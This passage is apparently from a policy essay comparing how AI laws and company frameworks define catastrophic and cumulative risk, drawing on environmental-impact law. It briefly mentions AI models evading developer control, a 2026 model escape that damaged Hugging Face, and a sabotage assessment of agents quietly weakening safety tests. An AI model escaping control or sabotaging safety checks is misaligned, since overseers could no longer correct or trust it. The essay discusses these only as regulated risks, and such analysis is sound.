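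*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that both accounts also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is far from obvious. AI development needs investors, electricity, chip factories and a fair amount of public order, and a society where many people have lost their incomes may supply less of each. The disruption caused by AI could therefore halt its development, possibly with terrible harm to people.

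Other critics think catastrophic scenarios distract from harm that is already happening. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories. They called the research behind the extinction warnings scant, but they too wanted assessors to look beyond individual users to effects on whole societies and the natural world. The two camps disagree about where such effects lead but would measure many of the same things.

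An assessor doesn't have to decide who is right. Under the 1986 American standard for improbable catastrophes, she would describe only the steps supported by credible evidence, such as falling demand for certain kinds of work.

### One and a half million missing jobs

Even the best-documented step is very hard to attribute. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the gap comes from people not being hired, rather than from layoffs, and point to AI as a possible cause.

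The fall of 700,000 is the difference between two counts. The other 800,000 are jobs that would exist if the old trend had continued, so their number depends on how the researchers drew the trend line. A hiring freeze is much harder to trace to its cause than a layoff, because a layoff has a date, an employer and often a stated reason, while a vacancy that a firm never advertised leaves no record.

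The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to AI. April 2023 was only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms had reorganised any work around a model. Interest rates had risen steeply over the previous year, and technology companies were shrinking after hiring too many people during the pandemic. AI probably explains more of the recent decline than of the early part, but the 1.5 million figure covers both periods.

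Economists can get closer by comparing groups of workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found in payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), used Danish records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any occupation they studied. Both findings can be right, since firms may stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of the people they already employ. Both studies also cover a period when models could do much less than they can now.

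Suppose later work showed that AI accounted for a third of the gap, or 500,000 jobs, and that one developer had 20 per cent of business use. That developer's share would be 100,000 missing jobs. But this calculation assumes that every hour of use replaces the same number of people, so an hour of reviewing contracts in place of junior lawyers counts the same as an hour of tidying up engineers' e-mails. No court should award damages based on such a figure. A ministry deciding whether to pay for apprenticeships doesn't need it, because it can base that decision on the total of 500,000.

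### Who should do the adding up?

This strengthens the case for a joint assessment by a public body, which can demand figures from every developer. A single developer can't see its competitors' figures and would generally prefer the total to be small. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also supports this division of responsibility, since it places much of the work of managing gradual risks downstream of the developer, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

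Environmental law offers several ways to assess cumulative effects. A 2001 European directive requires public authorities to assess their own plans and programmes, such as those for transport or energy, before anyone proposes individual projects. American agencies can write one environmental impact statement for a whole programme, as a federal court required for the breeder reactor programme in 1973. Under the US Clean Water Act, regulators work out how much of a pollutant a damaged river can take in a day and divide that amount among the sources. A regulator could similarly set a shared limit on the risk from forty AI models, although a small chance of disaster is much harder to measure than a pollutant in a river.

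There are objections to leaving everything to the public body. It has no data of its own, and a study that takes two years may describe models that people have stopped using. A developer with no duty to look may not notice that its model is taking over the work of junior accountants, and so may never mention it. And if no official has to respond to the findings, a joint study is a long forecast tied to no decision, like the regional coal statement that the Supreme Court thought pointless.

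Developers should measure their own contributions, and the public body should combine them. Each developer would report a small set of data in a common format, such as which entry-level tasks customers give to its model, how much of this work the model does, and how it scores on a shared set of hacking tests. The public body would publish the total and, if known, the threshold. It would also test the leading models side by side for shared faults. In its next assessment, each developer would then have to state how much of the room left below the threshold its model is likely to use, like the ski resort with its 200 hectares out of 300. The joint study's findings would thus inform each release decision.

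### The five cases added together

Every illness caused by a wrong medical answer in case A adds to the total harm, with no threshold to cross. The total is harder to estimate when users seek second opinions. A cautious user may ask two chatbots about the same pair of medicines. If each is wrong one time in a hundred and their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in ten thousand. But if both learned the same mistake from the same web pages, the second will confirm the first's wrong answer, and only testing the two together will reveal the problem.

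Errors do more damage when many employers' hiring tools share them. Suppose a hiring screen wrongly rejects an older applicant 30 per cent of the time, and she applies to ten employers. If the ten screens err independently, the chance that all of them reject her is about six in a million. If all ten employers fine-tuned the same model and their screens always make the same errors, the chance is 30 per cent. If the developer knows how many employers use its model for hiring, it should report the number.

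For case C, the assessor should start from the hospitals, as she started from the deer. A region can send ambulances elsewhere when computers fail at one hospital, but perhaps not when they fail at three in the same week. The other pressures on her list would include ordinary ransomware, staff shortages and winter flu. No developer could assess those competently, but a health ministry could if developers told it what their models can do and how many attacks they had blocked.

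The copying firm in case D can split its project much as the Irish foresters could. If the developer investigates any account that sends more than a million questions a month, the firm can open fifty accounts and send half a million from each. The developer therefore has to look for groups of accounts that behave like a single customer. A firm may also collect answers from several companies' models. Each company then sees only a modest number of questions, and the companies would have to share what they know to see the whole operation.

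Case E clearly belongs in the assessment as a cumulative effect, because no single actor needs to have caused such an effect. To judge how serious the fall in hiring is, the labour ministry would need a threshold for each profession, and it could start from the retirement rate. If 3 per cent of accountants retire each year, firms must train about that many new ones to keep the number steady, though they may train fewer if they expect to need fewer accountants.

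## Where AI laws and company frameworks now draw the line

None of the main AI laws requires developers to provide the figures a labour ministry would need to judge the fall in hiring. Legislators have mostly had sudden disasters in mind, such as a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes, and the leading companies had drawn up similar lists before the laws existed. The European Union comes closest to an exception because its definition of risk is wide enough to cover slow and scattered harm, although one phrase in it may exclude most of that harm.

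### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, whether it stems from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through deployers to users.

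The EU's definition of systemic risk treats downstream effects very differently from *Seven County*, which gave American agencies a reason to stop their analysis at the first separate project. The definition covers only risks that can spread through other people's products. It contains no rule about intervening acts and sets no minimum number of victims.

The words "specific to" narrow the Act's definition of systemic risk. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the risk has to be specific to capabilities at that level. The wrong medical answer in case A doesn't obviously qualify, since weaker chatbots give more wrong answers. Neither does the hiring screen in case B, since employers had biased screening software long before they could build it on a frontier model. One of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, reproduced in Mishcon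 de Reya's *Recital 111*, lets a model qualify for extra duties because of its reach as well as its capabilities. But that paragraph is about which models carry those duties, and a developer can still argue that a particular risk of such a model isn't systemic.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice want the European Commission to announce that it will enforce the code's systemic-risk duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. In a statement accompanying the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which sets out those duties, they say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have them. Their reason is that the AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that once covered a handful of models and may soon cover hundreds.

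On that reading, the definition excludes risks from abilities that models behind the frontier also have. Once several cheap models can do a junior accountant's work, the assessment no longer covers the resulting risk, just as most firms begin to use that ability.

### Two ways onto the EU's list

The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Signatories must assess four risks regardless of their own views on them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The cyberattack risk includes making such attacks much easier for malicious people to carry out, and the criminal in case C fits that description well.

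To identify other risks for the list, the developer first writes down those that could stem from its model, drawing on examples that include public mental health, non-discrimination, the environment, economic security and concentration of power. It must consider incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and anything relevant that the EU's AI Office has sent it. It then examines each risk's nature and its sources, which may include the model's tendency to discriminate, the number of people and businesses using it, and the way it interacts with other AI systems. Finally, the developer decides which risks are systemic, using the three essential characteristics in the Act's definition: a link to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the market, and the ability to spread at scale.

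The missing jobs in case E would meet most of the criteria in this procedure. Economic security is among the examples, the effect on the market is large, and it spreads through thousands of firms. Developers following the Code also extrapolate current rates of adoption when they look for risks, which is roughly how an economist would start. The outcome then depends on whether replacing junior staff is "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and a developer could answer either way in good faith. Whatever its answer, its report to the AI Office must describe how it identified risks of these kinds.

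A developer has a strong reason to leave missing jobs off its list of systemic risks. Under NEPA, an agency may approve a project even after finding that it will do great harm. But a signatory that identifies a systemic risk must set criteria for accepting it, and may release the model only if it meets them. A company that listed missing jobs would therefore have to say how many it considers acceptable, and no company will want to do that. The rule makes sense for weapons, but for diffuse harms a legislature would probably get a more candid study if it separated the study from the permission to release.

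The Code handles improbable disasters better. A developer must write scenarios, trace how the harm might happen, and estimate its probability and severity, though it may use a word such as "moderate" where it has no number. Like the American standard of 1986, the Code does not exclude a risk merely because it is unlikely.

Under the Code, signatories should also consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", other software into which people may integrate the model. This instruction appears in a recital, which guides how signatories interpret their commitments. Its fairly narrow rationale is that surrounding software can change what a model does, for example by making its safeguards less effective. A developer should therefore consider how its model behaves inside a typical recruitment product, and its report must explain its assumptions about how others will integrate the model. The developer doesn't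 have to assess each employer's hiring screen, a job the AI Act gives to the companies that supply and use such systems.

The Commission can now enforce the duties on systemic risk, so its reading of "specific to" matters more than the drafters'. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists five sets of Commission guidelines on the Act up to July 2026, none devoted to the definition of systemic risk.

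### Platforms already have a wider duty

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess systemic risks that stem from the design of their services or from "the use made of their services", which includes other people's behaviour. The Act names four groups of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; risks to public debate, elections and public security; and risks related to gender-based violence, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being. The Act sets no minimum size for a harm and does not require it to be specific to very large platforms.

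A chatbot that searches the web can have enough users to qualify as a very large search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025. If the Commission has designated a chatbot as one, wrong medical answers would belong in its assessment as a risk to public health, whether or not weaker chatbots make the same mistakes.

The platforms' first assessments, published in November 2024, were disappointing. In 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of European campaign groups, complained that the platforms had concentrated on users' harmful posts and said much less about how their own design might spread them. The reports also contained few figures from which an outsider could tell whether a remedy had worked. Campaigners are demanding readers, but their complaint is believable because the Act names broad categories of risk and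 lets each company decide what to measure within them. A company will naturally prefer to write about risks that its users cause.

The Act requires a board of national regulators to work with the Commission each year on a report about the most prominent and recurrent risks across all the platforms. The board relies on what the companies tell it, but it must at least compare their reports.

### California's three kinds of conduct

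California chose a much narrower scope. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
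2. It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The causal test in California's law is whether a model materially contributes to a disaster, which it can do even if the disaster would have happened without it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) paraphrases this as "could cause", which suggests a tighter link. Suppose again that ten developers release interchangeable models and criminals carry out 100 attacks a year, picking a model at random each time. Each developer can expect its model to contribute to ten attacks a year, and the ten figures add up to 100. The Shapley value gives the same answer, and no developer can reduce its share to zero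 by arguing that the criminals could have used one of the other nine models.

SB 53 contains a carefully worded substitution test. A developer may ignore the risk from information that the public can already find in much the same form, provided the source is "other than a foundation model". The developer can therefore cite a library book, but not a rival's chatbot. This baseline will become harder to apply as models write more of the web. If somebody posts a model's instructions for making a poison gas online, another developer could argue that the website is now the source.

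The biggest gap is in the second kind of conduct. If the criminal in case C directs the work himself, the model has meaningful human oversight, so on the plain wording the attack falls outside the definition however many patients die. If he gives an agent the hospital's name and leaves it to work alone, the attack may fall inside. This distinction might help a court decide how much of the blame belongs to the criminal, but it is a poor guide to what a developer should study, because the model needs much the same skill either way. The legislature did not make the distinction for weapons, where expert help to a human is enough to meet the definition. It also named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among its reasons for passing the law, so it may not have intended the gap.

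The threshold of 50 people in one incident excludes case A. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a chatbot that made 500 people ill each week would harm 26,000 in a year, but never more than one in the same incident. An earlier version that the California Assembly analysed set the threshold at more than 100 people. The legislature lowered it during drafting, but neither threshold covers harm that happens to one person at a time.

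SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it, so it applies earlier in a model's life than most tests from environmental law would suggest. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. An assessor working under this law would have had to consider escapes like the one in July 2026, although the damage to Hugging Face was far below the law's threshold.

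SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. A developer that reached the same dangerous capabilities with less computing power would have no duty under the law, however foreseeable the harm. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions.

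Each company also decides which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and what to do about them. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law does not require developers to mitigate risks at all. That is a little unfair, since a large developer must comply with its own published framework, which must describe how it applies mitigations. But a company can meet this requirement by writing a weak framework and following it.

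### What New York took out

New York's first attempt, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, treated harm by an "intervening human actor" as the result of a developer's activities only if three conditions held. Those activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. The other person's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them. The harm also had to be something that a different design, better security or better safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced.

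The clause therefore required a harm to meet three conditions: something like proximate cause, foreseeability, and the developer's power to prevent it. The second was the hardest to meet because it required a probable consequence, and an event can be foreseeable without being probable. Nobody can show that releasing a particular model will probably lead to an attack with a man-made virus, yet such attacks were one of the main dangers the Act was meant to address. A developer could have left them out of its safety planning on the ground that they would probably never happen.

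New York dropped the clause when it amended the RAISE Act. The governor signed the original Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The revised law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the old article and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

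The revised law still lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. This is a much better way to account for a criminal's choice, because the developer can raise it when someone tries to hold the company responsible but cannot use it to shorten the list of risks it studies.

New York gave up some good provisions in the exchange. The original Act's threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries did not require them to happen in one incident, so an agent that harmed people one at a time could have met it. The Act also required developers to say how they would test whether others could use their model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk, which is most of what an assessor would want to know in case D.

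The original definition of a frontier model included copies made by distillation if the computing for the copy cost more than $5 million. But the duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so a small firm that made such a copy would have had no obligations. The revised law does not mention distillation, and a copy counts as a frontier model only if its maker passes the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

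The revision also excludes a fall in share value from property damage. A cyberattack that cut a hospital chain's market value by $5 billion would therefore not meet the $1 billion threshold on that ground. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the final law narrower and less punitive than the version lawmakers passed in June 2025. The final law cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the original ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

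### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but its members have put forward three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bill to set uniform national rules on transparency, audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would make Sotomayor's test in *Seven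 County* easy to apply, since the scope of the assessment could follow the grounds on which the regulator may refuse approval.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (press release, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced its outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The regulator could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Such a limit is a rare attempt to address the combined effect of many small improvements, like the monthly updates that each look too minor to assess. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

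The draft's causal wording is clearest on liability. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would hold developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". An agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test fits this wording. The hospital attack in case C is harder to classify, because the criminal intended it and the developer did not. If "unintended" means that nobody intended the action, the draft excuses developers from liability for deliberate misuse, but if it means that the developer did not intend it, they are liable for nearly all such misuse. The sponsors should settle this before they introduce the bill, but neither answer is a reason to limit what the evaluators test, because the question is who pays.

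The proposals disagree mainly about who should set the standards. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organisations urged the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory. They argued that the leading companies' voluntary commitments to transparency reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". SB 53 is binding but has a similar weakness, because each company writes its own framework. Still, the platforms' first reports suggest that a scope written by the government can also fall short if nobody specifies the measurements.

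### The companies' own lists

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set five conditions for the risks the company would track most closely. The model had to have a plausible path to causing the harm, and the company had to be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm had to be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale, or at the same cost, using existing tools without frontier AI. Finally, it had to be "instantaneous or irremediable", so that people would either feel it at once or have no feasible way to undo it.

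The framework gave the tools available in 2021 as an example baseline for judging whether a risk is "net new". A fixed baseline stops developers from discounting a model's risks because rivals have released similar models, although OpenAI separately allowed itself to relax safeguards in response to a rival. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five conditions.

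The last condition is almost enough on its own to exclude case E, because entry-level hiring falls gradually and a government could in principle reverse the fall by paying for apprenticeships. But even a harm that can be remedied may continue for years because nobody is looking for it. Slowness is a reason to use a different kind of study, and perhaps a different assessor, but it is a poor reason not to study the harm at all.

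Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined a catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. This combines a but-for test with something like proximate cause. Taken literally, the definition would exclude a virus attack by a terrorist who followed a model's advice, since the terrorist would release the virus. Weapons were among the first things Anthropic tested for, so it did not apply the definition that literally. By 2025 its policy relied on thresholds for particular capabilities, such as giving significant help with weapons to people with only basic technical training.

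The company's pilot report on sabotage, published in October 2025, used a much longer causal chain. It assessed whether a model might take harmful actions of its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. If an agent quietly weakened a safety test, that could count even if the catastrophe came years later. However, the report covered only the model's own conduct and did not have to trace what customers or criminals might do with the model over the same period.

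Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the test was whether a capability would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely catastrophe can qualify. The test concerns marginal risk because it counts only the harm that the capability adds. The framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that might undermine human control and, for the first time, harmful manipulation. Five months earlier, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked risks and said it would handle the problem through other policies. The two leading developers made opposite decisions about manipulation from much the same evidence, which is a good argument for having someone other than the developers draw the line.

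Company frameworks cover somewhat more than their definitions suggest, because they test what a model can do instead of predicting particular events. For example, OpenAI designed its cyber threshold with enormous damage in mind, but a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in well-defended networks can also attack a single hospital, so the same test helps assess both risks.

### The texts side by side

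| Text | Whose acts count | Smallest harm that counts | Tests it combines | Cases it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer's, other people's and the model's | A significant impact on the EU market | Foreseeability, plus a link to frontier capabilities | C; D in part; E arguably; A and B doubtful |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform's and its users' | No fixed minimum | Foreseeability | A, if the chatbot is a designated service |
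| California's SB 53 and New York's revised RAISE Act | The developer's and the model's; other people's mainly for weapons | More than 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident | Foreseeability, material contribution, substitution by non-AI sources | C, if the model acts largely alone and the attack is very large |
| RAISE Act as first passed | The same, with three conditions for other people's acts | 100 people or $1 billion, not necessarily in one incident | Substantial factor, foreseeability, power to prevent | C, on similar conditions; D in part |
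| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Other people's and the model's | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, suddenly or irreversibly | A plausible path, substitution by older tools | C, through tests of hacking skill |
| Anthropic's policy (2025) | Other people's and the model's | Catastrophe, with no single figure | Capability thresholds | C in part; cyber skill had no formal threshold |
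| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Other people's and the model's | "Severe" harm, with no single figure | Marginal risk, weighted by probability | C, through tests of hacking skill |

Case C is the only one that appears in nearly every row, although the American statutes cover it least. The Third Circuit treated the criminal's free choice as decisive in the Oyster Creek case, but the companies give that choice little weight and test their models for misuse because they expect it.

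None of the texts clearly covers case B. Fisher Phillips points out that most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or deception, and that New York's Act is unusual in dealing with catastrophe. The gap matters less than it seems because the employer will often have duties under one of those other laws. But few of them help the employer find out which biases came with the model, so a frontier law should at least require the developer to test for age bias and pass on the results.

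Neither the Code nor SB 53 covers Case D. The Code treats theft of a model and the removal of its safeguards as sources of risk, and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. But a firm that distils a model buys its answers as an ordinary customer and doesn't steal the weights.

### Who looks at the slow harms?

There are good reasons for a short list of risks. A regulator can check whether a company tested its model's knowledge of pathogens, but not whether it thought hard enough about society. Developers employ people who understand hacking, and they can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Few of them employ labour economists, and none can repair a job market. A catastrophe may also leave no second chance to learn, so assessors should give it priority. Most of these reasons resemble those in Lord Sales's dissent in *Finch*.

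The argument from measurement is weaker than the argument from control. What developers can measure depends partly on what they have chosen to measure, and they pay for biology trials because weapons are on their lists of risks. They have also measured how well models do ordinary office work, for reasons unrelated to safety. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from 44 occupations on which experts compare a model's work with a professional's. A developer that knows how often its model matches an accountant could report that to a labour ministry, along with the number of customers who use the model for accounts.

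No single developer can stop the fall in hiring, so a developer should not have to solve the problem or hold back a model until it has. But that is no reason to exempt everyone from collecting hiring figures, which hardly anyone is now required to do. These laws would capture almost none of the accumulative catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes, because each step in it is too small or too slow to meet a threshold.

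The American offices that will receive developers' reports can do little to fill the gap. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents. New York's new office starts reporting a year later and must also cover developments relevant to the Act's purposes, which concern catastrophic risk. A fall in hiring is not a safety incident, so developers don't have to report it and neither office has to count it.

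## When to predict and when to monitor

A legislature that wants to measure AI's effect on jobs can require developers to forecast slow and distant effects before release, or to record what happens after release and reassess the model when something important changes. The choice depends on how accurate such forecasts are and how early an assessor can usefully make them. A US appeals court considered the question of timing in 1973, in a case about a type of nuclear reactor that the government wanted built across the country.

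### The breeder programme

Ordinary nuclear reactors need uranium-235, which is scarce. A fast breeder reactor surrounds its core with the much more common uranium-238, which turns into plutonium when stray neutrons hit it. After about ten years, a typical breeder would have made enough plutonium to refuel itself and fuel a second reactor of similar size. President Nixon called the breeder the country's best hope for clean and economical energy. Congress gave the breeder programme $130 million for fiscal 1972, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) expected the federal government to spend more than $2 billion in all.

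The AEC agreed it had to write an environmental impact statement for each test facility and demonstration plant. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information sued to require one for the whole programme, including the commercial reactors it was meant to lead to. The AEC replied that this would mean looking into a crystal ball.

The trial judge in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission*, Hart (1972), agreed with the AEC. Hart found no certainty that breeder reactors would ever be economical, and held that building the demonstration plant would be the first step to affect the environment significantly, so the AEC did not have to prepare an impact statement before then. During argument, Hart had said that E = mc² needs no impact statement and that everyone agrees one is due long before a thousand breeders are running, but that it is hard to say when in between.

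The appeals court reversed this ruling. Wright (1973), in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, reasoned that an assessor who waits until a technology is ready for sale will write an accurate statement that changes nothing, because by then the money already spent is a strong argument for using the technology. An assessor who starts too early can only guess. NEPA, he wrote, "requires predictions, but not prophecy". He gave agencies four questions for finding the right moment:

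1. How likely is the technology to succeed commercially, and how soon?
2. How much does anyone already know about its effects, and about the alternatives and theirs?
3. How far is the programme committing resources and closing off other options as it goes?
4. How severe will the effects be if the technology succeeds?

All four answers supported preparing a statement straight away. The AEC was confident of meeting its detailed schedule up to 1980. It had estimated how much radioactive waste one commercial breeder would produce. It admitted that the programme was slowing work on other new technologies. It expected about 600,000 cubic feet of concentrated waste by 2000, which would stay dangerous for hundreds of years.

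Wright's best point answered the objection that forecasting would require a crystal ball. The AEC had already written a cost-benefit analysis that ran beyond the year 2000 but put no figure on the environmental costs, and it was using such forecasts to persuade Congress to fund the programme. If the AEC trusted its forecasts enough to ask for the money, Wright saw no reason why it could not use similar forecasts to plan for the waste. A regulator can give the same answer to a frontier developer that tells investors how many firms will buy its next model and then says that nobody can foresee how people will use it.

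The ruling also treated developing a technology as an action that affects the environment, because utilities could not build breeders until somebody had developed them. That is little more than a but-for link, and the AEC would probably win on this point today because it could argue under *Seven County* that the utilities' reactors are separate projects. But the four questions don't depend on that part of the ruling, and a legislature can use them for any assessment it chooses to require.

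### What the statement achieved

In 1969, the AEC estimated how many breeder reactors utilities would order if a viable industry existed by the mid-1980s. *NEPA Evaluation of Technological Research and Development Programs* (1974), a law journal note on the case, gives the estimates as 49 in the 1980s, 453 in the 1990s and 733 in the following decade. Utilities placed no commercial orders in any of those decades. Congress stopped funding the demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, in 1983, after its expected cost had multiplied and uranium had proved plentiful.

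The total for waste from breeders was therefore badly wrong too. But the AEC could calculate such a total by multiplying the waste from one reactor by the number of reactors. The number of reactors was wrong, but the estimate of waste per reactor could still have been sound and useful to anyone who did build a breeder. Similarly, an AI assessor can measure how often a model gives dangerous advice about medicines, or how many steps of a hospital attack it can complete, and those figures will hold whether the model has a million users or a billion. She should report them separately from her guess about the number of users.

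The statement took two and a half years. By then the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) had taken over the programme, and its administrator, Robert Seamans, signed the findings on 31 December 1975. According to ERDA's *Final Environmental Statement, Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program*, the document was not, and at that stage could not be, "a dispositive assessment" of the effects of widespread use. It listed what was still unknown, including how to manage the waste, how to prevent plutonium theft, and how safe the reactors would be.

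Seamans used the statement to compare eight ways of pacing the research. He rejected the fastest options because they would have committed the country to commercial breeders before the research had produced answers. He also rejected long delays and every option that left out Clinch River. Under the plan he chose, ERDA would have enough information by 1986 to decide about commercial use, and would write another statement for the whole programme before deciding.

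A sceptic could fairly object that an agency with a large budget for breeders studied the matter for years and then chose its own "reference plan". The findings contain no evidence that the statement stopped anything, and Congress ended the project over money. Still, Seamans had separated the decision to continue research from the decision to deploy, listed the questions to be answered in between, and set a date for another review. These steps were more useful than the forecast of the number of reactors, and they would have stayed useful if the breeder had succeeded. Preparing the statement also delayed the programme very little, because the plaintiffs had not asked the court to halt research while the agency wrote it.

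### The four questions for a training run

The answer to the first question is even stronger for a frontier training run than it was for the breeder, because the developer will probably sell the model, and within months rather than a decade.

Before training starts, a developer knows how people use its previous model and how that model did on tests of hacking and biology, but it knows much less about what the new model will be able to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the company's own models, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. An assessor can therefore write conditional plans. For example, she can't know before training whether the model will be able to break into a hospital's network, but she can state what the company will do if it can.

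A training run costs a great deal of money, so Wright's worry about investment that "acts to compel" a technology's use applies directly. But the run doesn't close off the main options for release, which stay open until the developer publishes the weights. The worst effects on the lists of risks that companies and legislators use are as severe as any in the breeder programme.

These answers suggest two assessments instead of one. The developer would write a short one before training, covering containment, the abilities it expects the model to have, and the findings that would make it stop. It would write a fuller one before release, when it can test the model. Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973), a commentary on the breeder case, describes a similar "tiered" arrangement, in which a broad early statement precedes specific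 ones and needs only as much detail as current knowledge allows.

Wright also suggested that an agency should check regularly, perhaps once a year, whether a statement was due, and give reasons if it decided that one was not. Yearly checks are far too infrequent for AI, because a developer could start and finish a training run between two of them. It would be better to tie the check to events, such as a planned run much larger than the last one, and to keep the duty to give reasons.

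### How accurate are environmental forecasts?

The breeder is one example, chosen partly because it went so wrong. Two audits from the following decades give a fairer picture of ordinary practice.

In *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), the best-known American audit, Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher compared 239 forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements with what had happened. Fewer than a third of the effects clearly matched the forecast. Few clearly contradicted it either, mostly because the forecasts were so vague. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts contained a number. A forecast that a dam "may have some effect on fishing", for example, is consistent with almost any number of fish.

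Ralf Buckley's 1991 Australian audit covered only predictions precise enough to test. He scored each one by dividing the smaller of the predicted and actual figures by the larger. A perfect prediction scored 100 per cent, and a prediction of 100 tonnes scored 50 per cent whether the actual figure was 50 or 200. The average score was 44 per cent. Predictions averaged 33 per cent where the effect was worse than predicted and 53 per cent otherwise.

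An average of 44 per cent means that a typical forecast was off by a factor of a little more than two. Whether an error of that size matters depends on the decision. It would not have mattered in *Finch*, where including emissions from burning the oil multiplied the total by about 75. It could easily matter in a decision about a valley that has 6,100 hectares of winter range and a herd that needs 6,000.

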